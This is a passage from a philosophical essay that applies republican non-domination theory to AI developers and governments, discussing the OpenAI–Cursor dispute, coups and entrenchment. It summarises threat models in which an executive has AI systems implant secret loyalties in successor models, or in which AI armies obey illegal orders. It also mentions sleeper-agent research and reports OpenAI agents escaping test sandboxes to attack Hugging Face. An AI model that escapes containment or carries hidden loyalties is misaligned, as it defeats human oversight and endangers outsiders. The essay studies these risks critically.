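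Competition does less to protect people who have no dealings with the firm. Someone who lives beside a polluting factory cannot protect herself by buying from another company. Breaking up a large firm may reduce its influence over the government, but small firms can lobby together through a trade association. Competition can also force every employer to impose the same exhausting pace of work. No single firm then dominates the workers by setting that pace, since none could relax it and survive. But the workers may still have a complaint against a state that could limit working hours for all firms at once.

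Even where there are many employers, some workers can leave more easily than others. An apprentice who has been at a factory for a month can take much the same job at another factory nearby. But a machinist who has spent twenty years learning to run one company's equipment may have skills that no other firm will pay for, so a rule against unfair dismissal will protect her more than the presence of another employer.

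## Does controlling highly capable AI let a developer dominate?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI systems that can do much of the skilled work that firms and governments have depended on people to do. These developers decide who may use their systems and how. A developer dominates people if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in their basic liberties, and knows it has that power.

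### Four ways to interfere

Suppose a reporter relies on an AI system to search leaked documents, check figures and draft articles. The developer can close her account, which removes an option she had. It can change how the system behaves, for example by making it refuse questions about a certain company, which replaces her old option with a worse one. It can also shape what she sees. If the system's news summaries leave out lawsuits against the developer, she chooses her stories based on a false picture.

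Monitoring can also be interference, though less obviously, because a developer that reads a reporter's requests does not stop her from making them. Two options are different if the difference matters to the person choosing, and privacy matters to a reporter with sources to protect. So a developer that starts to keep her requests replaces the option of private research with research that someone else may read. Monitoring also shows the developer when it might want to use its other powers.

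Refusing someone access in the first place is harder to classify. A person who has never had an account loses nothing when a developer turns her down, much as Kolodny's drivers did not seem to interfere with the hitchhikers they passed. But refusal matters more as other people rely on the system. If every newspaper expects its reporters to work at the speed AI allows, a reporter without access may be unable to keep her job. The developer can then make her an offer she cannot refuse, which reduces her freedom.

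So far the argument only applies the definition, and it assumes only that developers can do these things. Whether they can do them at will depends on contracts, laws and rivals, and whether basic liberties are at stake depends on what people use the system for. The reporter can complain about a threat to free speech, but someone who can no longer use the system to design birthday cards has a much weaker complaint.

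AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, could bring many of these choices under one company's control. If a single agent handled a woman's messages, shopping, banking and news, its developer could interfere in nearly everything she did online. People may not end up using agents this way. The danger would be much smaller if she could easily move to another company's agent and take her records with her.

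### From adverts to hospitals

Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that simpler kinds of AI already dominate people, citing the algorithms that choose adverts and social media posts. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that adverts for rings don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him yet, as a slave might to avoid his master's anger.

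The comparison is strained, because keeping a proposal secret is hardly a basic liberty and the man can protect himself with a few clicks. Hamilton's wider and more serious claims are that these algorithms can shape what people think without their noticing, and that companies and foreign groups can use them to influence elections. Speech and voting are clearly important enough to count as basic liberties. But if an algorithm can choose what people see and not what they conclude from it, the company has much less power over their opinions than over what they see. How much less is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining domination.

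Jonne Maas, a philosopher of technology, is more concerned with the AI systems that hospitals, banks, courts and public offices use to decide who gets what. The argument of Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, has four steps:

1. People need these services in order to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who cannot get medical treatment, for example, may be unable to find a job.
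2. The services increasingly rely on AI systems to make their decisions.
3. The people who depend on these systems cannot control them or hold anyone to account for what they do.
4. So the companies and institutions behind the systems have unchecked power over those people's basic liberties.

Maas concludes that digital domination is a concern for every citizen of a modern, digital society.

Maas gives two main reasons for the third step. First, AI systems are often opaque, so it may be impossible to find out whose decision led to a harmful result. Second, even a full explanation would not be enough, because a dictator who explained when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects would still be a dictator. Maas thinks inviting the public to help design AI systems is also not enough. If developers can ignore what people tell them, or stop asking, then people take part only as long as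 the developers allow it. She therefore traces the problem to the law's failure to give citizens a way to force developers to listen. Even the European Union's AI Act, Maas (2025) notes in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, calls for providers to involve outsiders only "when relevant".

The example of the dictator is convincing and needs no evidence about AI, but the third step as a whole needs evidence of how well the law works in each country and each service. If a patient can appeal to an independent doctor, or sue the hospital and win, she has some protection however opaque the software is. Maas's patient is hypothetical, so to show that all citizens are dominated, Maas would have to show that such protections generally fail.

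Maas also groups developers with the institutions that use their systems, although the two have different powers. Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks patients for surgery. The hospital can overrule the ranking for a particular patient. The developer may never have heard of her, and can affect her only by changing how the system ranks people like her. She needs a right of appeal against the hospital, while the hospital needs a contract that stops the developer from changing the system without the hospital's agreement. Maas's argument is strongest against a developer when the hospital cannot do without the system and has too few experts to check it.

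The claim that gaps in the law are the root cause is true in one sense, but explains less than it seems to. Law is the main check on private power, so nearly all unchecked private power involves a gap in the law. For example, a legal gap lets an employer dismiss workers at will, but it does not explain why workers need the employer's jobs.

In her later work, Maas comes to think that interference by particular systems cannot fully explain domination, because it is hard to say who is dominated and when, as in the case of the mugger. She blames an economic order that leaves innovators largely free to release whatever they like. On this view, a law about hospital software would leave people just as exposed to the next invention. But the more Maas blames the economic order, the less her argument shows about any particular developer. A citizen might have a strong complaint against a state that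 failed to regulate AI, but a much weaker one against the company that made the system.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 shows how a developer can use its power to withdraw access. Cursor, a popular program for writing software, let programmers choose among AI models from several developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed 12 November as the final day.

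OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Its doubt came from the fact that two of Musk's companies that now belong to SpaceX, Twitter and the AI developer xAI, had already broken agreements with OpenAI. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said it would not supply any new models during the notice period.

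Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

OpenAI never carried out the plan. When the 12 November deadline came, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The program would keep OpenAI's models and get Astra, the most advanced of them. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic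 says OpenAI did not explain the reversal.

OpenAI clearly had the power to interfere with Cursor's business, and it knew this, since it announced what it was going to do. The contract limited when it could cancel and how long it could keep supplying the models after giving notice. But nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that anyone outside the company had to accept its reasons, so within those limits the decision seems to have been OpenAI's alone.

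It is less clear that anyone's basic liberties were at stake. Cursor and SpaceX are companies, and on Pettit's account their rights depend on the interests of people. SpaceX's shareholders might have lost money, but this would not have made them unfree. The programmers have a better claim, and OpenAI said they were the most affected. They can reasonably count the freedom to practise their trade among their basic liberties, but not the freedom to use a particular model in a particular program.

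Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three other ways they could keep working. They could buy access from OpenAI directly and connect it to Cursor, though this would cost extra and wouldn't work with autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's own coding agent inside Cursor, or switch to another developer's model. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and his 5% may have included people who used only OpenAI's models. Even so, most of them faced inconvenience and expense rather than the loss of their livelihood.

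OpenAI could have had power and chosen not to use it, so the December agreement does not prove that it lacked power. The agreement may show that using the power would have been expensive. Clubic reports a suggestion by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to give up revenue from a popular tool before selling its shares to the public. TechCrunch offered this only as a guess, but if it is right, the market restrained OpenAI to some extent. The programmers had no formal say at any stage. For three months they could not be sure which models they would be able to use in Cursor, and then two companies settled the question in private.

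The case would be much more serious if a developer cut off a small company because its founder had criticised the developer in public, and no other model could run her product. She and her staff could lose their livelihoods, and other founders would learn to keep quiet, like the shopkeepers who feared for their licences. There is no sign that OpenAI acted in response to criticism.

### Could users go elsewhere?

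Defenders of developers can point to how quickly a rival stepped in. Engadget reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep increasing the computing power available for the company's Claude models in Cursor. OpenAI's threat was weaker because a competitor wanted its customers, just as an employer's threats are weaker when other firms are hiring.

But rivals may turn away the same people. AI Central's *Access Revoked*, a commentator's blog post, says that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering buying Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, and OpenAI says its own terms resemble xAI's. Developers understandably do not want to help competitors copy their work, but such rules also weaken competition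 by making it harder for new firms to enter the market.

If every developer excluded the same person for its own reasons, she could not use any of their systems, although no single developer could have caused this alone. Jaarte might call the developers a diffuse collective that dominates her, while Pettit would direct her complaint to the state.

Competing developers can also depend on the same suppliers and investors. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, says that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. Anthropic was therefore relying on Cursor's owner for computing power while offering Cursor's users an alternative. According to a figure quoted in Maas's thesis, deals by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised in 2023. This is evidence of concentrated investment, but it is three years old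 and does not measure how many suppliers a hospital or a programmer can choose from today.

Open models provide a different kind of protection. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that others can download the model and run it themselves. The developer cannot then take back their copies or secretly change how those copies behave. This makes an open model a real check, unlike a promise to keep supplying a service. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

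Even if open models are some months behind the best closed ones, they limit what a developer can take away. A user who loses access to the best closed system can switch to the best open one, so she loses only the difference between them. That difference may be trivial for a solicitor who drafts routine letters, but a few months may be far too long for a company defending its network against attackers with the newest systems. The lag also matters more when users compete with one another, because a small disadvantage can lose someone a contract.

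This protection depends on things users do not control. They need computers powerful enough to run the model, or a company willing to run it for them, and the developer may not publish the next version. Governments can also restrict open models. According to UA.News, a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese open models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as capable as the leading systems, and that the United States has no competitive open model of its own. The committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out. A government may have good security reasons for such restrictions, but unless other open models replace the Chinese ones, American users will depend more on the closed developers.

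Ordinary law offers some protection too. Cursor's contract with OpenAI gave it nearly eleven weeks' notice, enough time for most programmers to make other arrangements. But Cursor was a large customer with a contract of its own. An individual usually has to accept the developer's terms, and if the developer can rewrite them whenever it likes, they restrain it no more than a promise would. Consumer law can protect individuals better where it sets minimum standards that the terms cannot override, but somebody has to enforce those standards, and a customer who has lost $20 is unlikely to go to court alone.

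Switching to another developer can also become harder over time. A small accountancy firm may find it easy to change systems after a week, but after three years its AI agent may hold every client's history and carry out routines that nobody on the staff remembers how to do. The firm is then in much the same position as the machinist whose skills suit only one company's equipment. Developers can make switching easier by letting customers export their records, but they have a commercial reason not to make it too easy.

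Competition therefore does much to protect people like Cursor's programmers, who can compare several models and switch between them in an afternoon. It protects a patient much less, because she does not choose the hospital's software and may not know that it exists.

### Power over a system that misbehaves

Developers cannot fully predict or control what their systems do, and this can limit their power. An agent has power only if it is able to interfere and knows that it is, so a developer that cannot foresee how its system will rank a particular patient has no power to choose her place in the queue. But Maas thinks that opacity makes domination worse, because it prevents people from holding anyone to account. The developer still knows that it can release, withdraw or retrain the system, and the patient will find those decisions harder to challenge if nobody can explain the results.

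How much power a developer keeps depends on the kind of control it lacks. Suppose a landowner has a guard dog that attacks on command nine times out of ten. His neighbours have almost as much reason to fear him as they would if it always obeyed. Now suppose the dog ignores his commands and bites anyone it meets. He can no longer threaten a particular neighbour, but he still decides whether to let the dog out, which would make walking past his house dangerous for everyone.

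OpenAI has been in a similar position. Engadget reports that its AI agents escaped from test environments that were supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Assuming that OpenAI neither ordered nor expected the attack, it did not use the agents to interfere with Hugging Face. But it had chosen to run the tests, and since the attack it has known that such tests can harm outsiders. If it could keep running them on whatever terms it liked, other people's safety would depend on its will, even though it could not choose the victims. Engadget also reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. That was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI chose to take it and can reverse it.

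A developer may also be unaware of what its system is doing. Suppose a recruitment system marks down applicants who have taken time off to care for relatives, and nobody at the developer has noticed. Like the landlord who has not read his lease, the developer cannot use a bias it does not know about. The applicants are still harmed, but their complaint is about the developer's carelessness or the state's failure to require proper tests. If an engineer finds the bias and the developer is free to leave it in place, the applicants depend on the developer's will.

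This seems to give developers a limited reward for not testing their systems, since a developer that never looks for biases never acquires the power that comes from knowing about them. The reward is limited because a developer usually knows that it could train its system to favour or disfavour almost any group, and it has that more general power whether or not it has discovered the biases already there.

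Some philosophers think automated decisions could make people freer. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and are not affected by hunger or bad moods. A bank's lending system might therefore dominate applicants less than a loan officer would. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that this depends on who controls the bank. Its officials must answer equally to citizens, and citizens must be able to challenge the system's decisions. Otherwise, the system may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

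Their claim that algorithms have no will may not hold for every future system. A robot that tidies glasses on a table meets Pettit's standard for agency, and an AI system that reliably pursued goals across many situations could easily meet it too. If such a system knew that it could interfere in people's basic liberties, and nobody could stop it, the system itself would dominate them. Those people would then have reason to want its developer to control it more closely, although this would also give the developer more power over them.

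## Does controlling highly capable AI let a government dominate?

A government with police, courts and prisons can dominate people without AI. But rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that did their work would remove this limit on rulers' power.

### Why rulers have needed people

Suppose a president orders the arrest of every opposition candidate a week before an election. Civil servants must find the addresses, judges must sign the warrants, and police officers must make the arrests. Some of them may think the order is illegal, or know one of the candidates. If enough of them refuse, work slowly or tell a newspaper, the arrests will not happen.

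*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, treats states' dependence on their people as the main reason states serve them at all. States that needed skilled workers built schools, and states that needed willing soldiers extended political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Elections matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect they matter less than the state's everyday need for people to pay taxes and obey the law without constant force.

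Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Governments that need little from taxpayers tend to listen to them less, and can use the revenue to keep the army and the social elite loyal. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's wealth, taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found any. But AI could have a stronger effect than oil, which has never made a whole country's workers unnecessary.

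Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite van Noort's argument that factory employment favours democracy because it makes mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. If that is right, a country whose factories run without workers loses some of this pressure towards democracy.

People can be needed and still not be free, however. Slave-owners depended on their slaves for almost everything. Being needed protects people only if they can bear the consequences of refusing to cooperate, and usually only if others refuse too. La Boétie's subjects lacked that second condition because they had no plan for refusing together.

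Refusal can also do harm, because soldiers who can disobey an illegal order can also disobey a legal one or turn on an elected government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. An automated army that reliably obeyed the law might end coups. But disobedience can be valuable even when nobody is plotting one. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), avoiding worldwide nuclear war has depended on sufficient human control, and it is an open question whether military AI would leave anyone able to disobey.

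### A toy calculation

Suppose a plan needs the help of *n* people, each independently refuses with probability *r*, and a single refusal stops the plan. The chance that nobody refuses is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as *n* grows.

| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses if *r* is 1% | Chance that nobody refuses if *r* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 50 | 60% | 99.5% |
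| 5 | 95% | 99.95% |

Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The plan will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If AI that never refuses does the work of 950 of them, the plan will succeed more often than not, even though each of the remaining 50 is as likely to refuse as before.

The assumption of independence makes the large group look safer than it is, because real soldiers watch one another. Suppose all 1,000 will do whatever one respected general does, and he refuses 1% of the time. Each soldier still has a 1% chance of refusing, but the plan now succeeds 99% of the time. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail, which discourages resistance. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal partly because they expect others to. So the same army may stop one plot and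 go along with another, depending on what its soldiers expect each other to do.

The calculation also assumes that any single refusal would stop the ruler. But a ruler can often replace an officer who refuses, and some coups have needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. As the right-hand column shows, a ruler can also raise the figure from 0.004% to 90% without any AI by filling the security forces with loyalists. AI would therefore add more to the power of a ruler whose soldiers would probably refuse than to that of one who has already purged his army.

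AI systems can refuse orders, though. A thousand copies of one system are likely to respond to the same order in the same way. If their developer has successfully trained them to reject illegal orders, a president who gives one will probably find that every copy refuses; otherwise, probably none will. A check that used to depend on many people's consciences would depend on how one system was trained and who can retrain it.

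### When leaders no longer need members

The same change could happen inside a company. Forethought imagines an AI developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The company keeps its name, board and legal form, but an executive who wants something unethical done no longer needs an engineer willing to do it.

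Large projects have usually needed large workforces. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade their staff that the work is worth doing, or at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a few people could do as much without having to persuade anyone.

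A leader would control such an organisation even more fully than Hobbes's single spokesperson controls a group, because the spokesperson still needs members willing to act on his word.

Officials are part of the state, so when their scruples hold them back, the state as a whole is only restraining itself. But those scruples are a real check on the president, because he cannot remove them by changing his own mind. Once machines have replaced the officials, the president loses that check and is restrained only by his own scruples.

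A government that controlled highly capable AI would still depend on the people who supply its chips, electricity, repairs and new versions, and those people could refuse. If it replaced a million soldiers and clerks with AI, it might come to rely on a few thousand engineers at one developer. It would have far fewer people to win over or threaten, and the engineers might have political ambitions of their own.

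### What governments can do already

The claim that AI already extends governments' power is easy to confuse with the claims that AI will make power easier to seize and that such power could last indefinitely. The evidence is best for the first claim.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six government AI systems from first design to current use. The six were a network of number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, and systems in the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The study found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although the researchers had expected them to differ sharply. Police and security services used data that other parts of government had collected for administration. Some systems recorded traits that identified vulnerable minorities.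 The law often failed to deter misuse, and staff ignored procedures requiring human oversight.

The study cannot show how common such practices are, because Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or controlling information, and had to rely on public records of partly secret programmes. Its finding about staff is still important. In those cases the government had kept its officials, and they could have objected, but officials provide little check if they approve whatever the system recommends.

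AI also makes the law cheaper to enforce. Most camera footage goes unwatched until someone reports a crime, but an AI system could watch all of it continuously. Bullock and colleagues warn that this could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a habit it had learned from human drivers. Applying the same standard to every human driver would seem draconian.

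Perfect enforcement of a traffic law might improve it, since millions of angry drivers would demand a more sensible rule. Republican theorists should worry more about a government that can see every offence and choose which to punish. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a police chief has a complete record of who has rolled through a stop sign and fines only journalists. Every fine is lawful, most drivers notice nothing, and reporters learn to be careful what they write. Cheap surveillance gives officials almost endless pretexts for treating like cases differently.

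Even well-meant reforms can help a later government abuse its power. According to *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), procedures that make AI-assisted decisions easier to review can also make them easier to manipulate after power changes hands. Dishonest officials can learn exactly what will pass review from the same rules that guide honest ones. This matters because governments that weaken democracy now often do so by formally lawful means.

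Despite all this, governments still need people. In 2023 the United States government began an inventory of its own uses of AI and collected more than 1,000. Bullock and colleagues found that most of them processed data or supported decisions, and that none were AI agents carrying out varied and complex tasks on their own. That inventory is now three years old, and AI has improved a lot since. But even a government that can quickly identify every protester still has to send police officers to arrest them.

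### Would power be easier to seize?

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* summarises three ways a few people might take over a country: an AI developer could use its own systems, military officers could stage a coup, or a political leader could entrench himself in office. Forethought explains most fully how each might work.

In its military example, a country buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers while tensions with a rival are rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when they conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, possibly including an order to surround the parliament. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, the generals are in a hurry, and it is hard to write down what a robot should do in a constitutional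 crisis.

A company executive would have to be more secretive. She could tell her company's internal AI systems to make the next generation loyal to her while it appeared to serve its users. That generation could do the same to its successor, and so on until a government installed one of these systems in its army. The president would then think he commanded the army, but the executive would control it.

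Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally until something triggers a hidden aim. Forethought nevertheless judged in 2025 that a secret loyalty would be hard to hide in a prominent system, because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. The danger would grow if AI took over those colleagues' jobs.

An elected leader who alone could use the most capable AI systems may be able to dominate without soldiers or secret loyalties. The systems could plan his campaigns, find gaps in the constitution and choose which opponents to prosecute. He could then remove the checks on his power one at a time, perhaps without giving others an obvious moment to resist.

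Coups have been very rare in mature democracies, which supports the view that soldiers' loyalty to the constitution has protected those democracies. The forecast that AI soldiers would lack this loyalty has less support. Generals have good reason to fear a robot army that will obey whoever gets control of it. Forethought itself expects armies to be cautious, but argues that competition between countries could overcome their caution. Its scenarios show how a seizure of power could happen, but not how likely it is. They also depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

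Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no plot. Each ministry automates its work because machines are cheaper and quicker and rival countries are doing the same. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens contribute less in taxes and labour, so the government loses less by ignoring them. Police can also use AI to predict where citizens will protest and get there before them.

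A guaranteed income, the obvious remedy for mass unemployment, could make this worse. It protects people from employers, but if most people lived on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes, the government would control their income and they would have little power over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it solves an economic problem by relying more on the state to behave well just as the state has less reason to.

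It is less clear whether anyone in this story dominates anyone else. If a president and his ministers can still direct the automated state, they hold unchecked power over everyone else. But if they merely approve advice they cannot understand, they have lost control along with the voters. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) uses "disenfranchisement" for humans' loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales has in mind a takeover by AI systems, but the term fits this case too. People could be disenfranchised without any human dominating them, but the automated state would also dominate them if it could form and pursue its own goals.

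### Could such power last?

Dictators die, and their supporters fall out or lose faith. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could change this. A regime cannot easily ensure that its human supporters stay loyal, but it might be able to with AI supporters, which it could also store and copy. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would need only a small coalition, so fewer people could force him or his successors to change course. Hadshar adds that strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing if machines did all the work and fighting, and that a regime ruling the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

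These conditions are much harder to meet than those for a coup. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a concentration of power does not in itself mean that everyone else loses power permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why every means of correction would fail. Loyal machines are a possible explanation, but the regime would have to preserve that loyalty through every upgrade for centuries. If it stopped upgrading the machines to avoid losing their loyalty, it might be unable to deal with new problems.

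Suppose it succeeded, and a child were born 200 years later under rules that the founder had laid down. By Pettit's definition, it is not simple to say whether he dominates her. He died long before she was born, so he cannot interfere at will in her choices, and she had no choices for him to interfere with during his lifetime.

The answer may depend on whether the system enforcing the rules is an agent. If it works out new ways to serve the founder's goals as circumstances change, it is an agent and can itself dominate a person living under the rules. If it only applies a fixed code, she has no living master, though she may have hardly any choices.

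Dying does not seem to free the founder from all blame. Someone who buries a mine can injure a child born years later, and a ruler can likewise close off options long before anyone wants to take them. While he lived, the founder could decide what later people would be able to do, and nobody could stop him. Pettit's objection to a robot government, that it could subject later generations to the will of those who installed it, supports this view.

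Every generation leaves laws, debts and borders to the next, so binding future people is not always domination. It depends on whether they can undo what they inherit. People who find a constitution intolerable can eventually change it, even if it is hard to amend, but an army of machines built to prevent any change would take away that option.

The same technology could also bind rulers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of two countries that sign a treaty and build its limits into their automated armies in a way each can verify. If neither government could remove the limits alone, they would be a check on both. But people born later might want to change the treaty.

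### Who would stand in the way?

Most powerful people would lose if one small group took control of everything. A ruler who no longer needs generals, judges or billionaires has little reason to share power with them, and Forethought notes that he could replace even the allies who helped him. Hadshar therefore thinks that almost everyone, including most of today's elites, has an interest in preventing such a takeover. This reply is strong because it relies on people's self-interest, which is more dependable than their virtue.

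But they would have to recognise the danger while they could still act, and secrecy and rapid progress would make that harder. Each would also have to expect support from the others, because a general who objects alone may lose his post. Some members of the elite may instead go along in the hope of being among the winners. Hadshar worries that if everyone expects someone else to seize power, some will try to seize it first.

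AI could also strengthen the people who watch the government. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could audit public bodies as they work, help officials consult millions of citizens, and give each citizen an AI agent to argue for her interests. A system that read every planning notice could have warned the tenants about the prison months before construction began and drafted their objection. AI could also help courts with too few clerks get through their cases sooner.

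Better systems might also treat people more fairly. American tax authorities audit many poor families who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could consider these families' circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich, though using it that way would be a political choice.

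Giving citizens more powerful tools could leave the state too weak. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are about equally strong. AI could make the state too powerful, but it could also help companies, criminals and other groups hide money, invent false identities and overwhelm regulators. On the republican view, if the state became too weak to enforce its laws, whoever was strongest locally would dominate people instead.

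AI may also serve rulers badly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) presents the case that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they rely on loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which machines can only imitate, and because automation will leave them with many redundant and resentful citizens. But a ruler doesn't need loyal machines if they reliably do what he says. The bigger problem is that they may not be reliable: OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, and a dictator would have reason to fear similar behaviour from an AI army. Hadshar notes that people who seek power may be less willing to use AI if they think it might turn on them.

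Nobody knows how capable AI will become, or how soon. Hadshar reports that leading researchers see a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every human task by 2047, while several heads of AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years. She also acknowledges that abilities such as persuasion may have a low upper limit. This uncertainty most affects the prospect of permanent rule, which requires machines to do nearly everything. Selective prosecution requires much less, and a coup falls in between, since replacing most of the people it needs may be enough.

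Governments may also be slow to use the AI systems they have. In one field study that Bullock and colleagues describe, an AI system identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the warnings.

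## Is there still a complaint if those in control mean well?

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer is honest and kind, but nobody outside the company could stop it from closing people's accounts or altering what they see. By Pettit's definition, the company dominates its users, much as the kindly master dominates his slave. This can seem an odd complaint against people who have never mistreated anyone. Some philosophers think the users should worry only about how likely the company is to mistreat them.

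### How likely is interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a person loses freedom only when an option is removed. They agree that slaves are unfree, but think freedom as non-interference can explain why. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) measures freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. A slave may be able to insult his master or visit his family, but he cannot do both if the master would lock him up for the insult. A slave who has to flatter his master to get his way has lost many such combinations, even if the master never touches him.

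Carter also relies on probability. According to Carter's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, later revised), people exposed to arbitrary power are less free because others are more likely to constrain them. This describes what usually happens, so it allows for exceptions. If the developer were certain never to interfere, its power would hardly reduce its users' freedom. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, points out that Carter and Kramer must also treat it as a contingent fact that democracy promotes freedom better than fascism does. Pettit thinks democracy and freedom are much more closely connected, because people who cannot control their government are unfree however it treats them.

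Goldwater thinks both sides are wrong to agree that a kindly master does not interfere. The walls of a cell interfere with a prisoner even while he sits still, and Goldwater argues that even a kindly master interferes with his slave in the same way. This is plausible for slavery, because the law closes many options to a slave whatever his master wants. It is less convincing for an AI developer, because a well-meaning company, unlike a wall, would let its users do as they liked.

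Unchecked power and a high chance of interference usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one people object to. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two accounts of freedom describe one thing or two things that tend to occur together. An artificial example can separate unchecked power from a high chance of interference.

### One per cent or three?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each have a million users. Suppose also that a user's chance of suffering serious interference with her basic liberties this year is the chance that the managers want to interfere multiplied by the chance that nothing stops them. The unchecked developer has scrupulous managers. The checked developer has much worse ones, but an outside body that they cannot dismiss blocks nine in ten of their attempts to interfere.

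| | Chance that the managers want to interfere | Chance that nothing stops them | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked developer | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Checked developer | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Unchecked developer with the worse managers | 30% | 100% | 30% |

If these chances do not depend on how users behave, the unchecked developer is better on the probability view, because about 10,000 of its users will suffer interference, compared with 30,000 of the other's. On the non-domination view, the checked developer is better because its managers cannot interfere at will, although they still have some power, since the check fails one time in ten.

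Supporters of the probability view have to explain away the sense that the unchecked developer's other 990,000 users also have a complaint. They can say that this sense comes from real life, where goodwill seldom lasts because companies change hands and boards replace chief executives. Let *t* be the chance that the worse managers take over the unchecked developer at the start of the year. Its users then face a chance of interference of (1 − *t*) × 1% + *t* × 30%, which exceeds 3% once *t* is more than 2/29, or about 7%. So people who care only about probability will often want checks as well. But if the original 1% already allows for takeovers and changes of heart, they must say that the unchecked developer's users are freer.

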